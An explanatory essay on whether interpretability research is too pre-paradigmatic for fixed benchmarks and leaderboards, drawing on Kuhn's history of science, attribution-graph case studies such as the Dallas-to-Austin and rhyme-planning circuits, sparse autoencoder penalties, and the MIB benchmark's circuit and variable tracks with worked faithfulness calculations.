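# The pre-paradigmatic science objection to early interpretability leaderboards

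## What interpretability researchers study, and what "pre-paradigmatic" means

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. Researchers disagree about how to judge their results. Some want common benchmarks, which are fixed tasks that score every method to show which works better. Others think the field is too young for that. They argue that nobody is yet sure what the right units of explanation are, and that a fixed set of tasks would tie everyone to its writers' guesses. A field in this condition is usually called "pre-paradigmatic", a term that comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied it to interpretability.

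### Looking inside a language model

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. It does this through many layers of arithmetic. Some of the numbers involved, called weights, are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Others, called activations, are intermediate results that differ with every prompt. Anyone who has the model can read all of these numbers, but no programmer chose them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

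Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal interactions. (People also use the name more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, counted four senses, the widest of which covers all interpretability research.)

Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a good model continues with "Austin". It could get there in two ways. Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so training might have linked one name directly to the other. Or the model might first compute Texas from Dallas, then Austin from Texas. Both routes give the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't reveal which one the model used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, and found activity representing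 Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin.

Researchers call a pattern of activity a feature when they take it to stand for one property or concept. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply match each concept to its own neuron. For example, Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore treat a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of the activity of many neurons in a layer, though sometimes the mixture comes down to a single neuron. One common tool for finding these mixtures is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a model's activity using only a few of many possible features. Researchers still disagree about what exactly should count as a feature. The introduction to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*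 compares features to cells but qualifies the comparison, since cells have a clear definition and features so far do not.

Features influence one another. In the Dallas case, the feature for Dallas strengthens the one for Texas, which together with a feature for "capital" makes the answer "Austin" more likely. A circuit is a set of components and connections like this one that together carry out a behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues drew theirs as an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one output on one prompt and of their influence on each other. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains that the tracing runs on a "replacement model", in which a more readable component replaces parts of the original model and is trained to imitate them. Because the imitation is imperfect, the graph directly describes only the replacement model and may be wrong about the original.

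Researchers could also be wrong if the Texas feature activates merely because Texas goes with Dallas, while the model reaches the answer by some other route. To find out, they intervene by changing a component and observing the result. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a test in which experimenters replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". That would be very odd if the model had only a direct link from Dallas to Austin. (When the replacement activity comes from running the same model on a different input, the procedure is called an interchange intervention.) Saphra and Wiegreffe see this freedom to intervene as the great advantage of studying neural networks rather than the human brain. A successful swap shows that the Texas features matter to this answer, but not whether a direct link also contributes or whether the model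 treats other cities the same way.

### Kuhn's scheme

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, began a year among social scientists in 1958 and was struck by how much they argued over which problems and methods were legitimate. Astronomers and chemists seldom did, though Kuhn doubted that they had firmer answers. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) explained the difference by paradigms, which are achievements that a whole community recognises and that provide it, for a time, with model problems and solutions. In a 1969 postscript he admitted to having used the word in two senses. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything the community shares, including its concepts, methods and standards. In the narrow sense, it is a solved problem that others take as their model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such a solved problem suggests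 new puzzles and ways of approaching them, and is also the standard by which later researchers judge proposed solutions. This last function matters most for disputes about benchmarks, because in Kuhn's account a field acquires its standard for judging solutions together with the achievement.

Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools compete. Kuhn's best-known example, in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, is research on electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Most of them read each other's work but still could not agree on which effects were basic. Some started from attraction and the charge that rubbing produces, and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic, but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction.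 A third group started from conduction and pictured electricity as a fluid that runs through bodies, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. All of these groups had theories and experiments, but they lacked a common set of results that every writer on electricity had to accept and explain.

Kuhn has a low opinion of the facts that people gather in such a period. Without a paradigm, everything that might bear on the subject seems about equally relevant, so people collect facts almost at random, and mostly those that are easiest to find. He calls the result "a morass". Seventeenth-century natural histories in the manner of Francis Bacon listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, beside the warmth of dung heaps, which no theory could handle for a long time. They also left out details. For example, chaff flies to a rubbed glass rod and then bounces off. The bounce is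 caused by electrical repulsion, but almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention it, because it seemed to be a mechanical effect.

In Kuhn's account, electrical research emerged from its early confusion through people with a definite and partly mistaken idea, so it would be a mistake to cite him in support of undirected exploration. Experimenters who believed in the electrical fluid tried to bottle it. They held a glass vial of water in one hand, connected the water to an electrical generator, then touched the water with the other hand and got a severe shock. These attempts led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, which Kuhn thinks someone exploring at random might never have discovered. The experimenters were wrong that the jar held the fluid. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar did more than anything else to make his theory the paradigm, even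 though the theory could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

Kuhn calls what follows normal science, which is work that solves puzzles inside an accepted paradigm. Electricians stopped arguing about foundations, designed special equipment and began to measure in earnest. Charles Coulomb's law of electrical attraction belongs to this period. Others had already tried to measure electrical forces, using ordinary pan balances and other devices, but had found no consistent regularity. Coulomb could design an apparatus to measure the force between point charges only because electricians by then held that every particle of the electric fluid acts on every other at a distance.

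Normal science gains precision by narrowing its field of view. It does not aim to find new kinds of phenomena, and its practitioners often fail to see those that don't fit. Kuhn calls a result that violates the paradigm's expectations an anomaly. The chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* describes a test much like a modern benchmark, which chemists of the 1770s used to measure the "goodness of air". They mixed two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. Ordinary air left one volume, and experience had taught them that any other gas would leave more. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both ran the test on what we now call oxygen, got a residue close to one volume, and took the gas for a kind of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that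 almost nothing remained. Chemists using the standard procedure had implicitly assumed that no gas could behave as oxygen does.

Both sides of the interpretability dispute could cite this story. Kuhn did not take it as an argument against standard tests. He thought that giving them up would leave no conceivable way to do research, and that only someone who knows precisely what to expect notices anomalies.

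If anomalies accumulate and scientists cannot resolve them, the community loses confidence in its paradigm and enters a crisis. The phlogiston theory was the prevailing account of burning, but by the early 1770s it had almost as many versions as there were chemists studying gases. Their work had begun to look like that of the schools that compete before a field has a paradigm. Kuhn defines a revolution as an episode in which an incompatible paradigm replaces the old one in whole or in part, as Lavoisier's oxygen theory replaced the phlogiston theory.

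Kuhn qualified his distinction between the periods before and after a paradigm, calling it "much too schematic" in the 1962 preface. In the postscript, he wrote that the early schools have paradigms too, and that what changes at maturity is the nature of the paradigm. A mature paradigm picks out challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and guarantees that a really clever researcher will succeed. On this later view, groups in a pre-paradigmatic field may have excellent tests of their own, but not tests that the other groups accept. Kuhn's scheme also doesn't settle what researchers in such a field ought to do. Researchers studying electricity came to agree when one school solved something impressive, which leaves open whether a shared set of tasks could have brought agreement sooner.

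### From a measurement to a publication rule

The terms "metrics" and "benchmarks" cover at least four different things, though people on both sides of the dispute tend to treat them as one. The objection from Kuhn applies much more strongly to some of them than to others.

In the Dallas example, a researcher who swaps Texas for California and records how far the probability of "Sacramento" rises has made a measurement. Case studies contain many such measurements, and hardly anyone objects to them. At worst, as with the pan balances, the researcher measures the wrong quantity, finds no pattern and tries another the next week, without affecting anyone else. Demands for rigour need not involve a shared set of tasks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) holds four common families of methods to the standards of falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds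 that none currently meets all three. Researchers can apply such standards to a single case study.

Suppose somebody collects two hundred prompts like the Dallas one, fixes the model and the scoring formula, and invites others to try their own methods of locating the intermediate step. This is a benchmark, or fixed suite. It makes methods easier to compare than when their inventors test them on different prompts with different formulas. But it also assumes that there is an intermediate step, that it sits somewhere in particular, and that finding it is the interesting problem. A method that revealed a quite different process behind the same answers might score badly or be impossible to score. The goodness-of-air test had the same weakness. The damage stays limited as long as people are free to ignore the suite or write another.

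A leaderboard is a public ranking of methods by their scores on a fixed suite. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of 2025 has two leaderboards. A leaderboard requires no new assumption about neural networks, but a high place brings attention, which gives researchers who want it a reason to choose problems that the suite covers and to tune their methods to its particular prompts. Finding out how strong this incentive is in practice requires evidence about the field, which Kuhn's history doesn't provide.

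The last step is a rule that a paper must beat the best existing score to get published. The rule doesn't have to be written down, as long as reviewers routinely ask for the comparison and reject papers that lack it. The objection is strongest here, because someone who had found the Texas step before anyone thought of testing for intermediate steps would have had no score to report, and so couldn't have published the finding. The rule also stops researchers from ignoring the suite and doing something else, which they could do at every earlier stage.

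Much of the argument confuses these levels. Showing that case studies need numbers supports measurement, which most opponents of leaderboards already accept. It is also easy to show that a beat-the-score rule would have shut out important discoveries, but that is little reason to oppose an optional suite. Benchmarks and leaderboards are the hard cases, and for both, much depends on timing. A set of tasks that would lock in a field's guesses if introduced too early may be what the field needs a decade later.

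## The case against early leaderboards

In 2020, people who studied the insides of neural networks had no shared way to tell good work from bad. Olah and colleagues noticed that two proposals kept coming up, both borrowed from neighbouring fields. Researchers from deep learning wanted an "interpretability benchmark" to measure how effective a method is, while those from human-computer interaction, who study how people use software, were more inclined to run user studies. *Zoom In* suggested that interpretability could also borrow from natural science. On this view, researchers should investigate a neural network rather as they would an organism, and make claims about it that could turn out to be false.

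A benchmark ranks methods, whereas this third standard applies to claims about a particular network, whatever method produced them. Olah and colleagues suspected that such claims were rare because it is hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network, and that evaluators had therefore fallen back on asking whether a method is useful. They proposed making smaller claims. Someone who understands a circuit of a few features should be able to predict what will change when its weights change, and for a small enough circuit the prediction can be worked out mathematically. However, each claim covers very little of the model, and *Zoom In* offers only a hope that many small claims will add up to an account of the whole.

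The main example in *Zoom In* is a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seem to detect curves, each at its own angle. The researchers generated images to make these neurons respond strongly, and the images showed curves. They checked which photographs activated the neurons most, tried artificial curves, and rotated photographs until one neuron stopped responding and the next in the family started. In the weights, they found that the incoming connections build a curve out of simpler curves and lines, and the outgoing ones lead to detectors for shapes such as circles and spirals. They also set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. Any of these seven tests could have counted against the claim that the neurons detect curves. The tests don't rule out that some other, rare stimulus also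 activates the neurons, as *Zoom In* acknowledges, and they don't show whether another research method would have done better.

The same tests worked on neurons that nobody had predicted. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth areas on the other, which probably helps the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Anyone listing in advance the features that methods should find would surely have included curves but probably not these detectors.

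### What a single number leaves out

In March 2024, Olah and Jermyn developed this attitude into an argument in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They directed it at summary statistics, numbers that condense a large body of data, and didn't discuss leaderboards. But a leaderboard gives a summary statistic about as much authority as it can have, so the argument applies to leaderboards too.

The argument starts from Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of points with nearly the same averages, spread and correlation. When plotted, one set shows a loose upward trend and another a smooth arch. The third is a straight line with one stray point, and in the fourth almost all the points form a vertical column. Olah and Jermyn conclude that condensing rich data into one number always hides most of what is there, so researchers who rely on such a number need to know what it measures. Established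 fields have had time to learn where their standard measures mislead. Adding more statistics works well for the quartet, since it's easy to invent one that separates an arch from a line, but somebody has to look at the plots first to know which one to invent.

A worse problem is that researchers can carefully measure a number that has little to do with what they want to know. Olah and Jermyn describe papers that define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some interesting property, and measure it with error bars and many line plots. They call this a kind of "Cargo-Cult Science", Richard Feynman's name for work that copies the outward forms of science. The error bars show how precise the measurement is, but not whether the metric corresponds to the property.

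They had made this mistake themselves while training sparse autoencoders. Training has to keep the number of active features small, usually by adding a penalty proportional to each feature's activity x. This penalty has a side effect called shrinkage, in which the autoencoder understates even features that should be strongly active, because weaker activity lowers the penalty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of February 2024 describes an attempted fix, a penalty of the form (A/B)·tanh(Bx). Near zero, this curve rises at the rate A, like the ordinary penalty, so it still discourages features that are barely active. For large x it flattens out, so shrinking a strongly active feature hardly reduces the penalty.

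The team judged the autoencoders by two numbers: how many features are active at a time, where fewer is better, and how much of the original model's performance survives when the autoencoder's version of the activity replaces the real one. The tanh autoencoders offered a better trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin, but people who looked at their features found them much harder to interpret. The team traced the problem to features that were active far too often, some of them more than 10% of the time. Adjusting the penalty or the autoencoder's design did not get rid of them, and the team put the idea aside. A leaderboard based on the two numbers would have ranked the tanh autoencoders above the ordinary ones.

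After the essay appeared, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of August 2024 compared six kinds of autoencoder using new interpretability scores. In one test, a language model sees examples of text that activate a feature, then has to guess which of two sentences, differing in a single concept, also activates it. In another, it sees examples for two features and has to match a new piece of text to the right one. This time the tanh autoencoders had about as many overactive features as other new designs, and those features were about as easy to interpret. The team's best guess was that other changes to its training recipe had fixed the fault, though it had not tested which. By January 2025 the tanh penalty was part of the team's standard recipe, according to that month's *Circuits Updates*.

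So the example supports Olah and Jermyn's warning, but it doesn't show that inspection can replace scores. Inspection revealed a failure that the two numbers didn't reflect. The resulting diagnosis was correct for those autoencoders, but it would have been wrong as a final verdict on the penalty. It also relied on a number, the frequency of each feature. And when the team wanted to know whether tanh had become acceptable, it built new scores, saying that it couldn't tell whether the new designs were a real improvement without a systematic way to evaluate interpretability. Unlike a public ranking, these scores were used privately, and Anthropic was free to change them the following month, though they would also work well in a public ranking.

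### Not knowing what to compare

Mature fields can often settle a question with one well-chosen measurement because they know the candidate answers. Olah and Jermyn's example is a gravitational-wave experiment that tests general relativity against a specific rival by measuring a quantity for which the two theories predict different values. But a physicist of the 1800s who listed possible sources of the sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, so comparing the items on the list could not have produced the right answer. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is in that physicist's position. Researchers first need to find out which hypotheses are worth testing, and a single number gives them too little information to search a very large space of possibilities.

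The example of the sun partly supports early measurement. Nineteenth-century physicists calculated that the sun could shine for tens of millions of years by slowly contracting, which was too short for many geologists. The mismatch was a sign that the list of known energy sources was incomplete, though physicists couldn't have inferred radioactivity from it. Measurements can reveal a similar gap in interpretability, for instance when every known method leaves a large part of a model's behaviour unexplained.

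Olah and Jermyn offer two explanations for why researchers use summary numbers anyway. The first is that ordinary charts need them. Showing thousands of features without summarizing them takes specially built interactive displays, so interpretability researchers have to make their own, much as early chemists blew their own glassware. The second is that numbers in a familiar format are easy to defend. This is reasonable in a mature field, where the community has already worked out which numbers to trust, but on their account young fields adopt the habit without having done that work.

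### A standard of rigour without scores

If numbers can't settle whether a finding is real, Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the "signal of structure", a pattern too intricate to be noise or a product of the instrument. Such a pattern must come from the thing under study, even if nobody understands it yet. They compare it to a statistical test without a hypothesis fixed in advance. Their main example is the cells that Robert Hooke saw through a microscope in the seventeenth century. Another is the grid of weights that connects a simple curve detector in InceptionV1 to a more sophisticated one. The positive weights form a curve that rotates with the angle of the detector.

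Under this standard, a striking enough pattern can show that something exists even if the researcher cherry-picked the examples. Hooke's cells would be real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull things and left them out. But judging how common the pattern is, or whether it explains most of what a network does, depends very much on what the researcher left out.

The structure can also come from the wrong place. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, often look detailed. Olah and Jermyn point out that some of them mostly reproduce the outlines of the original photograph, and so may show little about the network. Researchers need a separate argument or experiment to rule out every other source of the pattern before they can appeal to the signal of structure. Olah and Jermyn also warn that it is very easy to fool oneself with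 qualitative work. They ask for qualitative results to be "first class citizens" beside quantitative ones, and say they do not oppose quantitative research where it is appropriate.

### How researchers make an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues put this outlook into practice in March 2025. They call interpretability a pre-paradigmatic field still looking for the right abstractions, and describe qualitative investigations as "ultimately the best judge of a method's value". They reason that a microscope is as useful as the discoveries people make with it. Following how they made one of their attribution graphs helps show what kind of discovery they mean.

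A language model like Claude 3.5 Haiku alternates between two operations. Attention moves information from one word to another, and components called multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each word. The replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps attention but replaces the perceptrons with 30 million features. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the perceptron outputs at that layer and later ones. The team trained the features with the tanh penalty it had abandoned a year earlier, to keep most of them inactive at any one time. According to *Circuit Tracing*, about 235 of the 30 million features are active at a typical word or word-piece.

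Because the replacement is imperfect, the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, keep its attention patterns, and add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the original's activity and the replacement's. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but their size shows how much of the computation remains unexplained. Matching the output also doesn't guarantee that the corrected version arrives at it in the same way.

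When the attention patterns are held fixed, one feature's influence on a later one is its activity multiplied by the weight between them. If a feature has an activity of 5 and the weight is 0.4, it contributes 2 to the later feature. The later feature's total input is the sum of all such contributions, including those from error nodes and from the words of the prompt. These contributions are the connections in the graph.

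Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a pruning program removes the parts that have little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain. Researchers look at texts that activate each feature, label it, and combine features that do the same job on the prompt into a "supernode". For example, in a prompt that asks for an acronym, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Researchers group them because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. *Circuit Tracing* describes attempts to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the cases needed.

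The researchers finalize the labels and groups, then test the graph by intervening on the original model. They put most weight on changes in the model's answer. The way the intervention works guarantees that some of the internal effects will agree with the graph, so those effects don't test it.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the Dallas graph, the features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital". That group and the Texas features both activate a group labelled "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the groups one at a time. Suppressing the Dallas group reduced activity in the Texas group but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left Texas about the same. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. These results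 are more informative than a drop in performance, because each suppression removed a different part of the answer and left the other in place.

The researchers took the California features for the "Sacramento" swap from a second graph, which they drew for the same question about Oakland. It had the same shape as the first, with California in place of Texas. The swap also worked with places that are not American states, though some needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

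The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses the intermediate step and a shortcut at the same time. A benchmark that marked each prompt as either "two steps" or "memorised" would have wrongly treated the two as mutually exclusive. In a later review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, also combines a step through Texas with shortcuts. This is one case in one more model, but other groups had by then written their own versions of the software, so the finding no longer depends on Anthropic's tools alone.

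The way Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes makes a better case for open-ended investigation than the step through Texas, which few people would find surprising. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Suppressing or replacing these features at the line break changed the ending, while doing so at other positions had no effect. A suite built on the researchers' first guess would have rewarded methods for finding the choice in the wrong place.

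This is why Lindsey and colleagues want tools that make as few assumptions as possible about what they will find. They accept that simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis once someone has one, but they argue that coming up with it will often be the hard part, increasingly so as models become more capable. If each guess takes long to test and the right guess is hard to find, the delays multiply. They report that an experienced person with a graph can often see the main mechanism in under ten minutes, when the method works at all. They also say that many mechanisms surprised them, but they had not written down their expectations in advance, so their word is the only evidence for this.

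The same team does use scores in *Circuit Tracing*, which compares its replacement model with a simpler one trained separately for each layer. On one example prompt, both did almost equally well on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete explanations (0.80 against 0.78), so a ranking based on that measure would have placed them nearly level. They differed much more on a stricter measure that rewards only complete chains from the prompt to the answer (0.61 against 0.37). The team describes such metrics as a "useful guide" for improving its tools and for spotting prompts on which they do badly, but does not treat them as quantities to maximise for their own sake.

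### Later restatements

Since then the argument has shifted towards practical usefulness. At a workshop in December 2025, David Bau replied to Neel Nanda's proposal for "pragmatic interpretability", which would tie research more closely to measurable progress on practical problems. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to the glassmakers of Venice around 1600, who made excellent spectacles. Galileo ground the same glass into lenses for a telescope, impressed the Senate by showing it distant ships, and then, with no practical reason to do so, pointed the telescope at the sky.

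A reader objected that Galileo had been thinking about the great astronomical questions for years and hoped the telescope would help with them. Bau agreed and changed the text. The correction brings the story closer to Kuhn's account of the Leyden jar, whose discoverers also had a definite idea to pursue. It weakens the case for aimless curiosity, but not the case for choosing questions without a metric. Bau also doesn't object to benchmarks for model outputs, which the essay treats as the job of ordinary machine learning, while interpretability's job is to find out what goes on inside the models.

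In the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh makes a complaint that applies more directly to rankings. Yogesh argues that researchers who try to improve a safety metric by looking inside models must put in extra effort, then compete with methods that skip it. The work that survives is whatever beat those competitors, whether or not anyone understood more. Yogesh expects a scoreboard for results to crowd out one for understanding, though supporters of pragmatic work may hope to keep both. This prediction about incentives is plausible, but Yogesh offers no data for it.

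### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs roughly as follows.

1. A fixed suite has to specify in advance what methods should find and what counts as finding it.
2. Interpretability researchers do not yet know the right units of explanation, or which hypotheses to compare.
3. A suite written now therefore contains its writers' guesses, and may give no credit for a mechanism that they did not imagine.
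4. A score can improve while the property it is supposed to measure gets worse, and in a young field people often find this out only by looking at the results directly.
5. Researchers can check the findings of case studies in other ways, above all by intervening on the model.
6. A public ranking draws effort towards whatever it scores, and away from work that it does not.
7. At this stage the loss from that shift is greater than the gain from having comparable results.

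The first five steps support a weak conclusion, that scores should not decide what counts as progress. Someone who accepts it can still build a benchmark, publish the results and learn from them, as long as a discovery without a score is judged fairly. The strong conclusion, that leaderboards should wait, needs all seven steps. The last two are claims about how researchers behave and how much they would lose, so reasoning about Anscombe's quartet or the sun cannot establish them.

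Olah, Jermyn and Lindsey argue for the weak conclusion. None of the three texts proposes delaying leaderboards, and *Zoom In* only presents natural science as another option alongside the benchmark. Anyone who does want a delay also has to explain how to tell when the field is ready. The closest answer is a remark in Olah and Jermyn's reading list: "Once you recognize cells, you can count them." By that test the field as a whole is not ready, since researchers still disagree about what a feature is. But they can recognise an intermediate step like Texas well enough to swap it for another, and could start counting how often models use such steps. Leaderboards might therefore become appropriate at different times for different kinds of mechanism.

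## The case for a common benchmark now

Counting how often models take an intermediate step requires a method that finds such steps reliably. By 2025 researchers had many methods and no agreed way to choose among them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB* that this had itself become a problem. New methods kept appearing, and each paper used its own metric. If two papers report success on different problems, a reader can't tell whether the later method is an improvement.

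The result of a comparison between interpretability methods can depend heavily on how it is set up. Many researchers had moved to sparse autoencoders because they believed individual neurons were a poor basis for circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) noticed that earlier comparisons had taken their "neurons" from the output of each layer's perceptron, where the layer has already mixed its neurons together. When they used the activity from just before the mixing, their circuits needed about a hundred times fewer units. That removed much of the autoencoders' advantage, and a better way of scoring each unit's importance removed the rest. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost perfectly how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Neurons had seemed weak largely because of how people measured them.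 Arora and colleagues could show this because they ran both versions on an existing suite of sentences, with the same model and metric.

### What MIB holds constant

Mueller and colleagues sort most methods into two kinds, and MIB has a track for each. The circuit track is for methods that find where in a model a behaviour happens. Entrants submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component, which the organisers use to build circuits. The variable track is for methods that find which part of the model's activity represents a particular intermediate result, as the Texas features did in the Dallas example. Entrants submit a location in the model and a "featurizer", a rule for translating the activity there into new units.

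The benchmark's four main tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and science questions from an existing collection called ARC. In indirect object identification, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Mueller and colleagues explain on the benchmark's website that they chose the first two tasks because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because researchers had not. The variable track also uses RAVEL, a set of questions about facts such as which continent a city is on. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, and a small model trained to contain a known circuit. All are much smaller than the commercial models of 2026.

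Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, which are altered versions of the prompt. For the sentence about the store, one could end "Mary gave a drink to", which calls for "John". Experimenters copy activity from the altered prompt into the original, as in the swap from Texas to California. The choice of alteration strongly affects the result. Exchanging the names leaves the grammar alone, so the parts of the model that handle grammar do much the same thing in both runs, and swapping their activity has little effect. If one paper exchanged the names and another replaced the whole sentence, they could report different circuits even with the same method. Fixing the alterations removes this source of disagreement, but it also fixes what counts as part of the task.

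The prompts are split into public and private test sets. Anyone can check a method on the public set, while the private set makes it harder to climb the leaderboard by tuning a method to particular prompts. This only partly addresses the worry about incentives, because people can still tune methods to the four tasks in general.

Mueller and colleagues do not present any of these choices as neutral, and they acknowledge that a benchmark is a claim about what matters to a field. Critics of leaderboards say much the same, so both sides agree that MIB reflects its builders' judgement. They disagree about whether it is better to write such judgements down in one place, where others can criticise them, or to make them separately in dozens of papers.

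### Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, experimenters keep the connections inside it and replace everything outside with activity from the counterfactual input. They then measure how well the model still does the task, usually by the margin m between its score for the right answer and its score for the counterfactual one. Faithfulness puts this margin on a scale:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

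Here m(C) is the margin with only the circuit C intact, m(N) is the margin of the whole network, and m(∅) is the margin when experimenters have replaced everything. Suppose the whole network scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", so m(N) is 4. With everything replaced, the network is in effect given the other sentence and scores "John" 2 points above "Mary", so m(∅) is −2. A circuit that scores "Mary" 2.5 points above "John" gets f = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75.

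Each value of f describes one circuit, but a method can produce circuits of any size by keeping more or fewer of the connections it ranks as important. Mueller and colleagues therefore plot f against circuit size and summarise the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model difference (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. The following invented figures for two methods illustrate both measures.

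| Share of connections kept | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f for method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| f for method B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives method A a CPR of 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.50 = 0.90 and method B a CPR of 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.75 = 1.40. For CMD, A gets 0.06 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.10 and B gets 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.50. So B does better on CPR and A does better on CMD. A method that found nothing useful until it had kept the whole network would have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75.

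A circuit can do better than the whole network because some components work against the right answer. In GPT-2 small, for example, a few attention heads lower the score of the correct name, so a circuit that leaves them out will give "Mary" a larger margin than the full model does. If that margin were 7 in the example above, f would be 9/6, or 1.5. Mueller and colleagues report CPR values as high as 3.20. Because f can exceed 1, it is not the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit explains, and in an appendix they call faithfulness "fuzzy and unbound".

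"MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark" introduced two measures because people were using the word "circuit" for two things. Some meant the part of the model that does the task well, which is what CPR rewards. Others meant the smallest part that behaves as the whole model does, mistakes included, which is closer to what CMD rewards. Papers that each chose their own metric could overlook this difference, but anyone writing a common test had to address it. Building the benchmark therefore led to a small piece of conceptual progress, which counts against the idea that benchmarks can only freeze the concepts a field already has.

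Both measures weigh all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with fewer than 1% of the connections account for a hundredth of the curve, and those with more than 50% account for half of it. But in a case study, a researcher who wants a diagram that a person can read cares almost entirely about the circuits under 1%.

### Which methods find circuits best

The most direct way to learn whether a connection matters is to swap its activity and see how far the margin moves. Even a small model has tens of thousands of connections, so researchers usually estimate the effects instead. Edge attribution patching multiplies the gradient, which is the rate at which the margin responds to a tiny change in a connection's activity, by the size of the full swap. This estimates the effect of every connection at once. The estimates are inaccurate when the response is uneven, for instance when a tiny change does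 nothing but a large one flips the answer. A variant, EAP-IG-inputs, blends the original input into the counterfactual one in several steps and averages the gradients across the steps.

EAP-IG-inputs was the best method on average. More generally, averaging several gradients worked better than using one, and choosing individual connections worked better than choosing whole components. A method that learns directly which connections to keep also did well. Mueller and colleagues say these results increase their confidence that the field has made real progress, since a refinement with a clear rationale helped across tasks and models that its inventors had not picked.

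The model with a known circuit complicates this picture. Because its true connections are known, the organisers can score a method by the chance that it ranks a true connection above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71, and the best method scored 0.81. One small artificial model can't overturn an average over several natural ones. But the method that best preserves a model's behaviour is apparently not always the one that best recovers its mechanism, and nobody can tell the two apart on natural models, because their true circuits are unknown.

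### Scoring a variable

The variable track uses interchange interventions. Its builders write a simple algorithm for the task, with named intermediate variables, and ask whether some part of the model's activity plays the role of one of them.

Suppose a multiple-choice prompt offers four colours labelled A to D, and the third is right, so the answer is "C". A second prompt labels its options P to S, and the first is right, so the answer is "P". One possible variable in the algorithm is the position of the right answer. If we set that variable to "first" while the algorithm works on the original prompt, it will answer "A". The experimenter then runs the language model on the original prompt, but replaces the activity of the features that supposedly carry the position with their activity on the second prompt. If the model also answers "A", the features behaved as the position variable should.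 If it answers "P", they carried the letter instead, and if it still answers "C", they probably carried nothing relevant. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

On this measure, distributed alignment search (DAS) generally did best. DAS is supervised, meaning it learns from examples with known answers. It trains on pairs like the ones above, looking for directions in the activity that produce the predicted answers when swapped. Its success is not very surprising, since this training closely resembles the test.

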